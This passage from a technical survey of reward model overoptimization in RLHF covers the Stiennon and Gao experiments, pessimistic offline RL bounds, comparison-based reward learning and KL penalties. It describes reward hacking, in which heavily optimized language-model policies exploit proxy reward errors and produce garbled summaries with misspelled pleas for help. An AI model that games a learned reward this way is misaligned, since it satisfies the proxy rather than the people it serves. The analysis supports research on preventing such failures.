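Successful retraining does not prove that the reward model is right, because a model that relies on the wrong features can do no harm until the environment changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward models fitted to the true rewards on an expert's runs. In two simple grid worlds, policies trained on the learned and the true rewards earned almost the same return, although the two reward functions differed substantially. In a modified world, the learned reward would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of zero.

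### Summaries judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) looked for the same failure in language models that wrote short summaries of Reddit posts. To see how far they could optimize, they trained several policies, with KL penalties of different strengths, against an earlier version of their reward model. This version had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 human comparisons. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts.

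Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preference fell as the predicted reward rose. One of the most heavily optimized policies began its summary of a post about taking up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of other posts also described an employee, a roommate and a landlord as acting "stubbornly", and ended in misspelled pleas for help. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

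This policy had moved very far from the data. Stiennon and colleagues measured distance by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio between a policy and the supervised model it started from, taken over the policy's own summaries. The comparisons used summaries from people, supervised models, and policies with a divergence of at most 3.2, or a density ratio of at most about 25. The overoptimized policy had a divergence of 250, or a ratio of about 10¹⁰⁸.

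The paper's two main policies stayed at divergences of 14 and 18. By then the team had added comparisons of summaries from policies with divergences of up to 19. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time.

Coverage was clearly poor, but the experiment does not separate its effect from those of other causes. Labelers agreed with each other on only 72% of the training comparisons. Capacity also mattered, since doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the data raised it by 1.1. Some evidence also suggests that the reward model learned the wrong features. More than half of the posts came from a forum about relationships, where people often ask for advice. The team later tested a reward model of the same size on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where such requests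 are out of place. When they added "What should I do?" to a summary, the model scored the longer version higher about two-thirds of the time. It may have learned to treat requests for help as a sign of a good summary, which would explain the pleas.

A drop in a reward model's accuracy on the new policy's outputs is ambiguous. The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs from a supervised model but only 62.3% of pairs from the optimized policy. Agreement among labelers also fell, from about 71% to 60%, so the second set was probably just harder to judge.

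### A larger reward model in place of people

Human judgments are too expensive and noisy for measuring this decline precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. Its score counts as the true reward by definition. The experiment ran as follows:

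1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt.
2. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response to which it gave the higher score.
3. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimized a policy against a proxy and measured its gold score along the way.

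*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger than the proxies because human preferences are presumably too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates this.

Gao and colleagues used two optimization methods. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It can make a response at most n times as likely as under the starting policy, so the density ratio is at most n. They used values of n up to 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

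With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The downturn had no fixed location:

- Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the downturn and reached a higher peak.
- More comparisons also gave better gold scores and a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.
- Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one had less to gain.
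- Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling before its gold score peaked. At a given proxy score, the two methods looked more alike.
- A KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The team suspected that two proxy reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Among reward models trained on the same kind of data, lower held-out error may therefore indicate a better final policy.

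The labels contained no noise, but the proxies still made errors, and selecting for high scores also selects for overestimates. Could this selection alone explain the downturn? Suppose that the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error, and that the true reward is normally distributed too. Then each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true reward by

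Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)].

If the two variances are equal, the gain is half a point. With this kind of error, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The fall in the gold score must therefore come from another kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy leaves the training data. Gao and colleagues consider this the main cause, and their example is again a proxy that rewards length past the point where it helps.

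Their experiment does not test that explanation directly. Using more comparisons and a larger proxy both helped, but they did not vary which policies the compared responses came from. The experiment therefore rules out noisy labels as a necessary cause but does not separate the effects of coverage, capacity and features. It also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

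### Later confirmations and revisions

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on response length, as the capacity and feature explanations predict. But correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

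Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the earlier formulas with one derived from information theory, which accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The new formula holds across model sizes, levels of label noise and optimization methods. In their account, true performance can level off instead of falling after a certain amount of optimization.

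The retraining failures can sometimes be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses human preferences to learn a correction to a faulty reward function. Policies trained from scratch on the repaired functions were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. Training for longer than during the repair improved the result in the pandemic simulation, but the paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, because longer optimization can make a repaired function unreliable again.

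## Pessimism: competing only with what the data cover

Without all-policy coverage, nobody can bound in advance how much a reward model overrates the responses of the policy the optimizer picks. Pessimism removes this overestimation term from the regret bound by scoring each response at the lowest reward that is plausible given the data.

Suppose the developer has a width b(x, y) for every prompt and response, such that the true reward r lies between r̂ − b and r̂ + b. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the average of r̂ − b. Then for any other policy π, which theorists call the *comparator*,

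J(π) ≤ E_π[r̂ + b] = E_π[r̂ − b] + 2E_π[b] ≤ E_π̂[r̂ − b] + 2E_π[b] ≤ J(π̂) + 2E_π[b].

The first inequality holds because r is at most r̂ + b, the second because π̂ maximizes the penalized score, and the third because r is at least r̂ − b. Therefore

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2E_π[b].

The right-hand side contains only the comparator's average width, so how well the data cover π̂ no longer matters. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call the inequality folklore and note that this guarantee for the pessimistic choice holds whatever the problem's structure. With many steps and known dynamics, the bound grows by the usual factor of 1/(1 − γ).

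The bound holds for every comparator at once, so the learner doesn't have to choose one. Suppose the best policy is worth 1 but has an average width of 0.3, while a second policy is worth 0.9 and has an average width of 0.05. Comparing π̂ with the best policy guarantees that π̂ has a regret of at most 0.6. Comparing it with the second policy guarantees that π̂ is worth at least 0.8, and therefore has a regret of at most 0.2.

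### The rare response again

In the earlier example with two responses, one was worth 1 and the other was worthless but had a learned reward of 2. Suppose each learned reward is an average of human ratings, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. Among 10,000 ratings, the worthless response appears once, and that rating happened to be 2. Chen and colleagues use the width

b = √(2 log(4A/δ) / n),

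where A is the number of possible responses, n is the number of ratings for the response in question, and δ limits the probability that the guarantee fails. For A = 2 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| | Good response | Worthless response |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 |
| Number of ratings | 9,999 | 1 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 2 |
| Width b | 0.03 | 3.19 |
| Learned reward minus b | 0.97 | −1.19 |

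The pessimistic policy gives the good response. Its regret is zero, and the bound guarantees at most about 0.06.

Without the penalty, the optimizer picks the worthless response whenever its single rating exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time. Collecting more ratings of the good response does not lower this probability. With the penalty, the rating must exceed about 4.15, which happens roughly once in 60,000 cases.

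In general, if the best response has a training probability of 1/C⋆, it receives about N/C⋆ of the N ratings, so its width is of order √(C⋆/N). Rashidinejad and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for a single prompt. In Chen and colleagues' version, the regret is at most

4√(C⋆ log(4A/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ, once N is at least 8C⋆ log(2/δ). For C⋆ = 2, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.17 with 100 possible responses and 0.24 with a million. The number of bad responses hardly matters, and neither does how rarely they appear. For C⋆ of at least 2, the guarantee matches the earlier lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

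The weight on the penalty matters too. With no penalty, the rule picks the response with the highest average rating, and as the penalty becomes very large, it picks the most common response, as an imitator would. For a single prompt, imitation is the better rule when C⋆ is below 2, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal for every C⋆. With two or more prompts, imitation loses this advantage. When C⋆ is between 1 and 2, picking the most common response to each prompt can leave a regret of C⋆ − 1 however much data there is. The penalized rule comes within logarithmic factors of the lowest possible regret for every C⋆.

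### Penalties over many steps

When the learner must also estimate where actions lead, an overestimate at a late step raises the estimates at all the steps before it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply the penalty at every step. For a task of H steps, their algorithm works backward:

1. At the last step, the value of what comes afterwards is zero.
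2. The learner estimates each action's value from the records, as its reward plus the pessimistic value of the next state.
3. It subtracts a width from this estimate and cuts the result off at the smallest and largest returns still possible.
4. In each state, it picks the action with the highest result, which becomes the state's pessimistic value for the step before.

The regret is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the average width on the states and actions that the *best* policy visits.

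Jin and colleagues call the part of regret that pessimism removes *spurious correlation*. This is a form of the optimizer's curse that arises because the learner uses the same data to make the estimates and to choose among them. If someone had fixed the policy before seeing the data, the errors would average out. The remaining regret comes from uncertainty about the states and actions the best policy would visit, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can remove it.

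The theorem makes no coverage assumption. If the data miss the best policy's path, the widths there are large and the bound is weak, but it still holds. The data must come from the environment in which the policy will act, but whoever collected them may have chosen the actions in any way, even adversarially. The demanding assumption is that the widths are valid for all states, actions and steps at once.

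Jin and colleagues construct valid widths for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In these environments, the width can be small even for a case that never appears in the data. In the earlier example of three responses with linear rewards, the third reward equals twice the second minus the first. If the data contain the first two responses equally often, the third response has an infinite density ratio, but its width is only √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, times as large as theirs.

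For a finite table of states, Rashidinejad and colleagues use widths that shrink with the number of records for each state and action. With S states, the regret is of order

√(S × C⋆ / ((1 − γ)⁵ N)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues present a later version that makes a width smaller where the value of the next state varies little. It replaces the fifth power with a third, which matches the lower bound for tables. At γ = 0.99, this reduces the required number of records by a factor of 10,000. Neither version needs to know C⋆.

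### Judging a whole policy at once

Subtracting a width from each response's estimated reward separately can be too cautious. Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well. The first gives a reward of 1 to a new response to prompt 1 and a reward of 0 to a new response to prompt 2, and the second does the reverse. If the prompts are equally common, a policy that gives both new responses is worth 0.5 under either function. But the lowest plausible reward of each new response is 0, so if each is penalized separately, the policy's estimated value is 0. The policy would then rank below an old response known to be worth 0.3.

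*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by applying pessimism only to the value of the whole policy. For each candidate policy, the learner keeps every function in its class that nearly satisfies the policy's Bellman equation on the data. It scores the policy by the lowest starting value among these functions, then picks the policy with the highest score.

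Writing |F| for the number of candidate value functions, |Π| for the number of candidate policies and V for the largest possible return, the regret against any comparator with coverage coefficient C is of order

V√C / (1 − γ) × √(log(|F||Π|/δ) / n).

Here C can be smaller than the largest density ratio. It is the largest ratio, over functions in the class, of the average squared Bellman error on the comparator's cases to the average on the data. Cases missing from the data therefore raise C only if some function in the class has a larger Bellman error on them. If a candidate policy collected the data, C is 1 for that policy, so the learned policy cannot be much worse than the one that collected the data.

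The algorithm still needs a strong assumption about the function class, which must contain a good approximation to the value function of every candidate policy and satisfy completeness for each one. It is also impractical because it would have to evaluate every candidate. Xie and colleagues offer a faster variant, but its general bound shrinks only as n^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the original algorithm.

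*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does not require completeness. Its learner fits a value function and the density ratio of the target policy, with a penalty for leaving the data distribution, and it requires realizability for both. This does not contradict the earlier impossibility result with planted states, because in that setting any class of density ratios containing the right one would have to be enormous.

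| Method | Coverage needed for low regret | Main other assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | All policies | Completeness |
| Pessimistic value iteration, general form | Small widths along the best policy's path | Valid widths everywhere |
| Value iteration with lower confidence bounds | The best policy | A finite table of states |
| Bellman-consistent pessimism | The comparator, as far as the function class can detect | Realizability and completeness for every candidate policy |
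| Zhan and colleagues' method | The policy it is looking for | Realizability of a value function and a density ratio |

### The best covered policy may be a poor one

These guarantees are weaker than the all-policy bounds, under which a learner with all-policy coverage approaches the best policy overall. A pessimistic learner approaches the best policy that the data cover, which can be worse than the best policy overall by as much as the whole range of rewards.

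In the two-response example, suppose the rare response is worth 2, so that its single rating was exact. Its pessimistic score is still −1.19, so the policy still gives the response worth 1 and now has a regret of 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because a comparator that always gives the rare response has an average width of 3.19. As in the two-worlds argument, one noisy rating cannot reliably distinguish this case from the one in which the rare response is worthless.

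Competing with covered policies is still much better than copying the data. Suppose 10% of the recorded responses to a prompt are worth 0.9 and the rest are worth 0.2. An imitator averages 0.27. A policy that always gives the better response has a coverage coefficient of only 10, so with enough ratings the pessimistic learner gets close to 0.9. It cannot find a response worth 1 that the data rarely or never contain, unless the reward model can generalize to that response with a small width.

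### Is pessimism really better than optimism?

Xiao and colleagues question whether theory favors pessimism. They study rules for choosing among k options, where option i has a fixed number of records n_i. Each rule picks the option with the highest average reward plus α/√n_i. A negative α is pessimistic, a positive α is optimistic, and α = 0 gives the greedy rule, which ignores uncertainty. For a wide range of α on both sides of zero, the worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible.

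This result follows from the worst case, in which the best option may have the fewest records and every rule can miss it. The unavoidable regret is of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest number of records for any option, and all three kinds of rule come close to it.

The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has many records, while optimism does well if all the bad options have many records, because the learner can then rule them out and pick a good option that has few. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism did better when the data concentrated on the best or tenth-best option, and optimism did better when the data included few records of the best ones. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can be close to optimal on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which its regret is arbitrarily many times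 larger than that of another rule with a good worst case.

They nevertheless give two reasons to prefer pessimism. First, it needs many records of only one good option, while optimism needs many records of every bad option. If five of 10 options, chosen at random, have many records, the regret bound is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. Second, pessimism does better when regret is judged relative to a problem's difficulty, measured by the error of the best available estimate of the top option's value. On this measure, pessimism stays within a factor of order √(log n), where n is the total number of records, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse.

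Rashidinejad and colleagues' results do not conflict with these, because they consider only problems in which the data cover the best option. Under that condition, the greedy rule's regret can stay constant while the regret of pessimism goes to zero. The condition is more plausible when the records come from a competent policy. Language models can also produce a huge number of bad responses, and no dataset could contain enough records of each to make optimism safe. Optimism becomes useful when the learner can collect new labels.

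### Where the widths come from

The derivation assumes valid widths, and nobody knows how to guarantee them for neural networks. Counting records works for a small table, but almost every possible response to a given prompt has no ratings, so a width based on counts would be as large as possible nearly everywhere. The number of possible responses is not itself the problem, since it enters the formula through a logarithm, and the natural logarithm of 10⁴⁷ is only about 108. A useful width has to generalize from similar responses, as the reward model does. Xie and colleagues call such an uncertainty estimate highly nontrivial to obtain for general function classes.

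The usual substitute is an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models on the same data from different random starting points, then uses their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested both rules with five reward models in the gold-model setup, including runs with 25% label noise. Both rules almost eliminated the fall in the gold score under best-of-n sampling. They reduced it under reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

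Disagreement between ensemble members reveals only the errors that differ between them. If the labels favor longer responses, or the data never show that a phrase is out of place, all the members can make the same mistake. Suppose the error on a new response has a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and a part specific to each member with a standard deviation of 0.2. The members' scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval extending twice that far (0.4) on either side of the mean score contains the true reward only about 31% of the time. Adding members does not help, because averaging leaves the shared part unchanged.

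When widths are too small, the chosen policy's coverage matters again. Write v for the amount by which r̂ − b still exceeds the true reward, or zero if it does not. The same steps as before give

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π[r − r̂ + b] + E_π̂[v].

The last term is an average over the chosen policy's own responses, and optimization favors responses with large v. In effect, r̂ − b is a second reward model, and optimization selects for its overestimates just as it did for those of r̂.

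A width too small to be valid can still help. In the two-response example, a valid width for the worthless response must be at least 2, the size of the error. But any width above about 1.03 lowers that response's score below the good response's 0.97, so the optimizer picks the good response. With a width of 0.5, the worthless response still scores 1.5 and the regret is 1, the same as with no penalty.

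## Learning from comparisons: an estimate that converges and a policy that does not

The guarantees for pessimism so far assumed that the learner sees rewards or noisy scores, but reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied this setting for rewards that are linear in known features. They showed that the maximum likelihood estimate can get steadily closer to the truth on the recorded comparisons while the policy that maximizes the learned reward does not improve.

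### An error measured only where the data are

Suppose each response y to a prompt x has a vector φ(x, y) of d known features, and its true reward is θ⋆ · φ(x, y) for an unknown parameter vector θ⋆. In a language model, the features could be the internal representation from which the last layer computes the score, which Liu and colleagues say has 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA 7B. Let zᵢ be the first response's feature vector minus the second's in comparison i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability σ(θ⋆ · zᵢ), so fitting the reward model is logistic regression on feature differences.

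Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate and Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆ its error. Zhu and colleagues measure the error by

‖Δ‖_data = √(average of (Δ · zᵢ)² over the n recorded comparisons).

This is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gap on the recorded pairs. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Δ‖_data ≤ c √(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ√n),

where c is a constant and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. If no gap exceeds 2, γ is about 0.1. If gaps can reach 10, it is about 0.00005. A labeler facing a gap of 10 picks the worse response only about once in 22,000 times, so the choices show that the gap is large but hardly how large.

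The error in the data norm shrinks as 1/√n, but this norm doesn't measure error in directions absent from the data. If Δ is perpendicular to every zᵢ, then ‖Δ‖_data is zero, however long Δ is. If only one comparison in n involves some direction, an error of size s in that direction contributes s/√n to the norm. The bound also shrinks as 1/√n, so s need not shrink as n grows.

### Four actions and one informative comparison

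Zhu and colleagues build their counterexample on this last case. It has one prompt and four actions, and θ⋆ is (−1, 0.1) if we leave out a third feature that is zero for every action. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, one is between a₂ and a₃, and none includes a₄.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| True reward | −0.9 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |
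| Comparisons, for n = 10,000 | 9,999 | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward if a₂ beats a₃ | 1.46 | 1.36 | 0 | 0.10 |

The many comparisons between a₁ and a₂ give a precise estimate of the second parameter, the gap between them. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about the first parameter. The true gap between a₂ and a₃ is −1, so a₂ wins with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When a₂ wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the first parameter grows, so only the assumed limit on the size of θ keeps the estimate finite, and the estimate is about 1.36 instead of −1.

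A greedy policy, which maximizes the learned reward, then picks a₁ and has a regret of 1. If a₃ wins instead, the greedy policy picks a₄ once n is large enough to show that the second parameter is positive. The expected regret therefore approaches 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove a looser lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. The error of 2.36 in the first parameter adds only 2.36/√10,000, or about 0.02, to ‖Δ‖_data. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimate converged in this norm, but the greedy policy's regret did not go to zero.

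The theorem is stated for a single sampling distribution, but the design in the proof changes with n, because the number of comparisons that include a₃ stays at one. If 1% of comparisons included a₃, then about 100 out of 10,000 would include it, a₃ would win most of those, and the greedy policy would almost never fail. So the result applies to data whose gaps persist as the data grow. Preference data for language models may well be like this, since new comparisons mostly involve responses similar to the old ones.

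Rankings of more than two responses do not remove the problem, since a pair is the simplest ranking. The InstructGPT team split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate from these pairs converges, as does one that uses the likelihood of the whole ranking. The whole-ranking estimate has lower variance when there is a lot of data.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

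Zhu and colleagues' remedy applies pessimism to the parameters:

1. The learner computes θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. It keeps every θ whose distance from θ̂ in the data norm is at most f, the bound on the error.
3. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these parameters gives it, relative to a reference feature vector v.
4. It picks the policy with the highest score.

Write φ(π) for the average features of the responses that π gives. The score has the closed form

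θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − f × Λ(π),

where Λ(π) is the largest possible ratio of |Δ · (φ(π) − v)| to ‖Δ‖_data over all parameter errors Δ. In words, Λ(π) says how much an error on the recorded comparisons can grow when the learner evaluates π. By the same steps as for ratings, the regret is at most 2f × Λ(π⋆), which is of order

Λ(π⋆) √(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ√n).

If some direction is missing from the data, Λ can be infinite, so the learner adds a small constant to the norm to keep Λ finite.

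In the example, let v be the features of a₃, which are zero, and let f = 5/√n, which is wide enough here to contain the true parameters. For n = 10,000, the penalties are 5 for a₁ and a₂, zero for a₃ and 0.05 for a₄. The scores are −3.54, −3.64, 0 and 0.05, so the pessimistic policy picks a₄. With fewer than about 2,500 comparisons, the penalty on a₄ exceeds 0.1 and the policy picks a₃, which gives a regret of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that regret on this problem is at most of order log(1/δ)/√n.

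No algorithm can improve on the general rate by more than a constant factor when reward gaps are bounded. Any algorithm has regret at least of order Λ√(d/n) on some problem with Λ(π⋆) at most Λ. The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. On each prompt, one response appears in only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons, and it is either slightly better or slightly worse than a response that appears much more often. The learner sees only about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons involving the rare response on each prompt, so it cannot detect gaps much smaller than Λ√(d/n). For d = 4,096 and Λ = 2, reaching a regret of 0.1 takes about 1.6 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

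### The choice of reference

Subtracting v is necessary because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature's weight, so without subtracting v, the penalty on both would be very large, even though the data give a good estimate of the difference between their rewards. With v = (1, 0), the penalty is small on the first response and zero on the second.

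Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. This choice fails in their own four-action example. The most common action there is a₂, and relative to a₂ the uncertain actions are a₃ and a₄, which now receive the penalty of 5. The pessimistic policy therefore picks a₁ and has a regret of 1, regardless of how the single informative comparison turned out. This is worse than the greedy policy, which fails 27% of the time. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because Λ(π⋆) is now about 100, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

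The data don't determine whether a₁ and a₂ are better or worse than a₃ and a₄, because only one noisy comparison links the two pairs. If the first parameter were +1 instead of −1, v = 0 would be the choice that leads to a regret of 1. Pessimism guarantees that the policy is at least as good as the reference, so its success here depends on the reference coming from the better pair.

### Feature coverage and density ratios

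Λ(π) measures *feature coverage*, and it can rank policies in the opposite order from density ratios. The best action, a₄, never appears in the data, so its density ratio is infinite. But its Λ is about 1 when a₃ is the reference, because the gap between a₄ and a₃ equals the gap between a₁ and a₂, which is measured almost 10,000 times in the data. Action a₁ makes up half of all recorded responses, so its density ratio is about 2, but its Λ is about 100 because it is compared only with a₂.

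This last discrepancy depends on how the developer pairs responses. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same policy, common responses are also often compared with each other. The advantage for a₄ comes from assuming that the reward is linear, and disappears if that assumption is wrong. For rewards that are not linear in the parameters, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that does not shrink with more data. They also note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and see the usual penalties that keep a policy near its reference as a practical substitute.

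### What no number of comparisons can settle

Comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant, which is harmless, but they leave a more serious ambiguity when the responses to a prompt fall into groups that are never compared with each other. Suppose labelers compare A only with B and C only with D, and that A and C each win 73% of the time. Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B fit these choices, and so do rewards of k + 1 for C and k for D, for any k. C is the best response if k is positive, and A is the best if k is negative. More comparisons of the same kind cannot determine which response is better.

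If each response has its own separate reward, as in a table, the comparisons must form a connected graph to avoid this. A chain of comparisons then links any two responses, and the reward gaps along the chain add up to the gap between them. The maximum likelihood estimate is finite only if the graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. In the four-action example, a₃ either never wins or never loses, so the first parameter goes to its limit.

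A reward model with shared features can link responses that nobody compared directly, as the linear reward did for a₄, but the link is only as reliable as the features. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program. This does no harm when each prompt asks for one or the other, but it does when a prompt allows both.

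If people compare all pairs of state sequences, their choice probabilities determine every return up to one additive constant, and therefore the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites this result from Skalse and colleagues. The probabilities need not determine the reward of each state. For example, if one state always follows another, shifting reward between the two (with the right discount) leaves every return the same.

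### Comparisons of whole trajectories

In many tasks, labelers compare an agent's complete runs, called trajectories. Zhu and colleagues extend their bounds to this case by adding up the features along each trajectory. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues drop the linear assumption and allow any reward for the trajectory as a whole. Their learner keeps all reward functions in its class whose likelihood is close to the maximum, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories. The guarantee requires realizability and coverage of only the comparator policy.

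But the data must cover whole trajectories, which is a much stronger condition than covering each step. If a good policy's density ratio is C at each of H steps, its ratio for the whole trajectory can be C^H. For C = 2 and H = 30, that is about a billion. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step is not enough in general, even if the trajectory's reward is a sum of step rewards.

A two-step example shows why. The first action is A or B, and the second is C or D. Half of the recorded trajectories are A then D, and half are B then C, so each action appears in half of the trajectories. In one possible world, A and C earn 1/2 each and the other actions earn nothing. In another, B and D earn 1/2 each and the others earn nothing. Every recorded trajectory has a return of 1/2 in both worlds, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way. Yet the best trajectory is A then C in the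 first world and B then D in the second, and the best trajectory in one world earns nothing in the other.

The data here come from a process whose second action depends on its first. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, assume instead that both trajectories come from one policy whose actions depend only on the current state. With a single state per step, such a policy would also produce A then C a quarter of the time. Under this assumption, and with realizability and completeness, coverage of the steps is enough. For a reward that adds up over steps, regret is of order H²√(C/n), up to factors that depend on the preference model. They prove that no method can improve on this dependence on H and n when the label is a numeric total rather than a comparison. This dependence is worse by a factor of H than when the learner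 sees a reward at every step.

The additive reward matters too. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories despite good coverage of the steps.

Computation is a separate obstacle, because finding the best worst-case policy in Zhan and colleagues' method is intractable in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces this search with a game between a policy and a model, which needs no explicit set of plausible rewards. The guarantee still requires coverage of trajectories. In continuous control tasks, the method performed about as well as the best existing ones.

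For a language model, the trajectory is the response, so the density ratios for responses used so far are already ratios for whole trajectories.

### Preferences that follow no reward function

If people's preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response, which leaves regret undefined. Theorists then look for a *minimax winner*, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. One always exists if policies can randomize. Huang and colleagues prove that having data that covers a minimax winner is not enough to find one.

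The proof uses one prompt, four responses and two possible worlds. In the simplest version, the data contain only two of the responses, A and B, in equal shares.

| Chance that D wins | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Against A | 50% | 100% |
| Against B | 100% | 50% |
| Against C | 0% | 100% |

In both worlds, A, B and C each beat one another half the time. No reward function could produce these preferences, because it would have to rate the three equally, and they would then fare equally well against D, which they don't. Always giving A is a minimax winner in the first world, and always giving B is a minimax winner in the second. Each of these policies has a density ratio of only 2. But the data look the same in both worlds, and a learner that picks the wrong policy loses every comparison with D. Even the best compromise, a mixture of B, C and D, loses 62.5% of the time to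 some opponent in at least one world.

Under general preferences, an unseen response can decide which of the covered policies wins, even if it would not win itself. The learner therefore needs to know how its candidates fare against every possible opponent. With a reward function, an unseen response cannot change which covered policy is best. It matters only if it is better than the covered responses, and pessimistic guarantees do not extend to such responses.

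A sufficient condition is *unilateral coverage*, under which the data cover every pairing of a minimax winner's response with another policy's response. *REBEL* (2024) shows that the unilateral coefficient lies between the all-policy coefficient and its square, so the condition is equally impractical for language models. It comes from Cui and Du's (2022) work on two-player games, and *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the impossibility result to games in which agents learn from preferences. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) shows that the difficulty also remains when a developer leaves the model unchanged and only selects among its samples.

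Huang and colleagues give a weaker sufficient condition. Some well-covered policy must do almost as well against the learned policy as its strongest opponent does, but the data need not cover every opponent. In the example above, the data do not contain D, the only response that beats A or B.

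## Staying close to the reference policy: what KL and chi-squared penalties guarantee

Nobody can guarantee valid confidence widths for neural networks, so developers usually use a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. This penalty requires no uncertainty estimate, because developers can compute the probability of any response under both policies. How well it substitutes for pessimism depends on how heavily it penalizes responses that are rare under the reference policy.

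### Two ways of reweighting the reference policy

Suppose the reference policy also generated the reward model's training data. The density ratio is then w(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). For a single prompt, the KL-regularized objective is

E_π[r̂(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref), with KL(π, π_ref) = E_π[log w(y)].

The policy that maximizes it is the exponential reweighting from before,

q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

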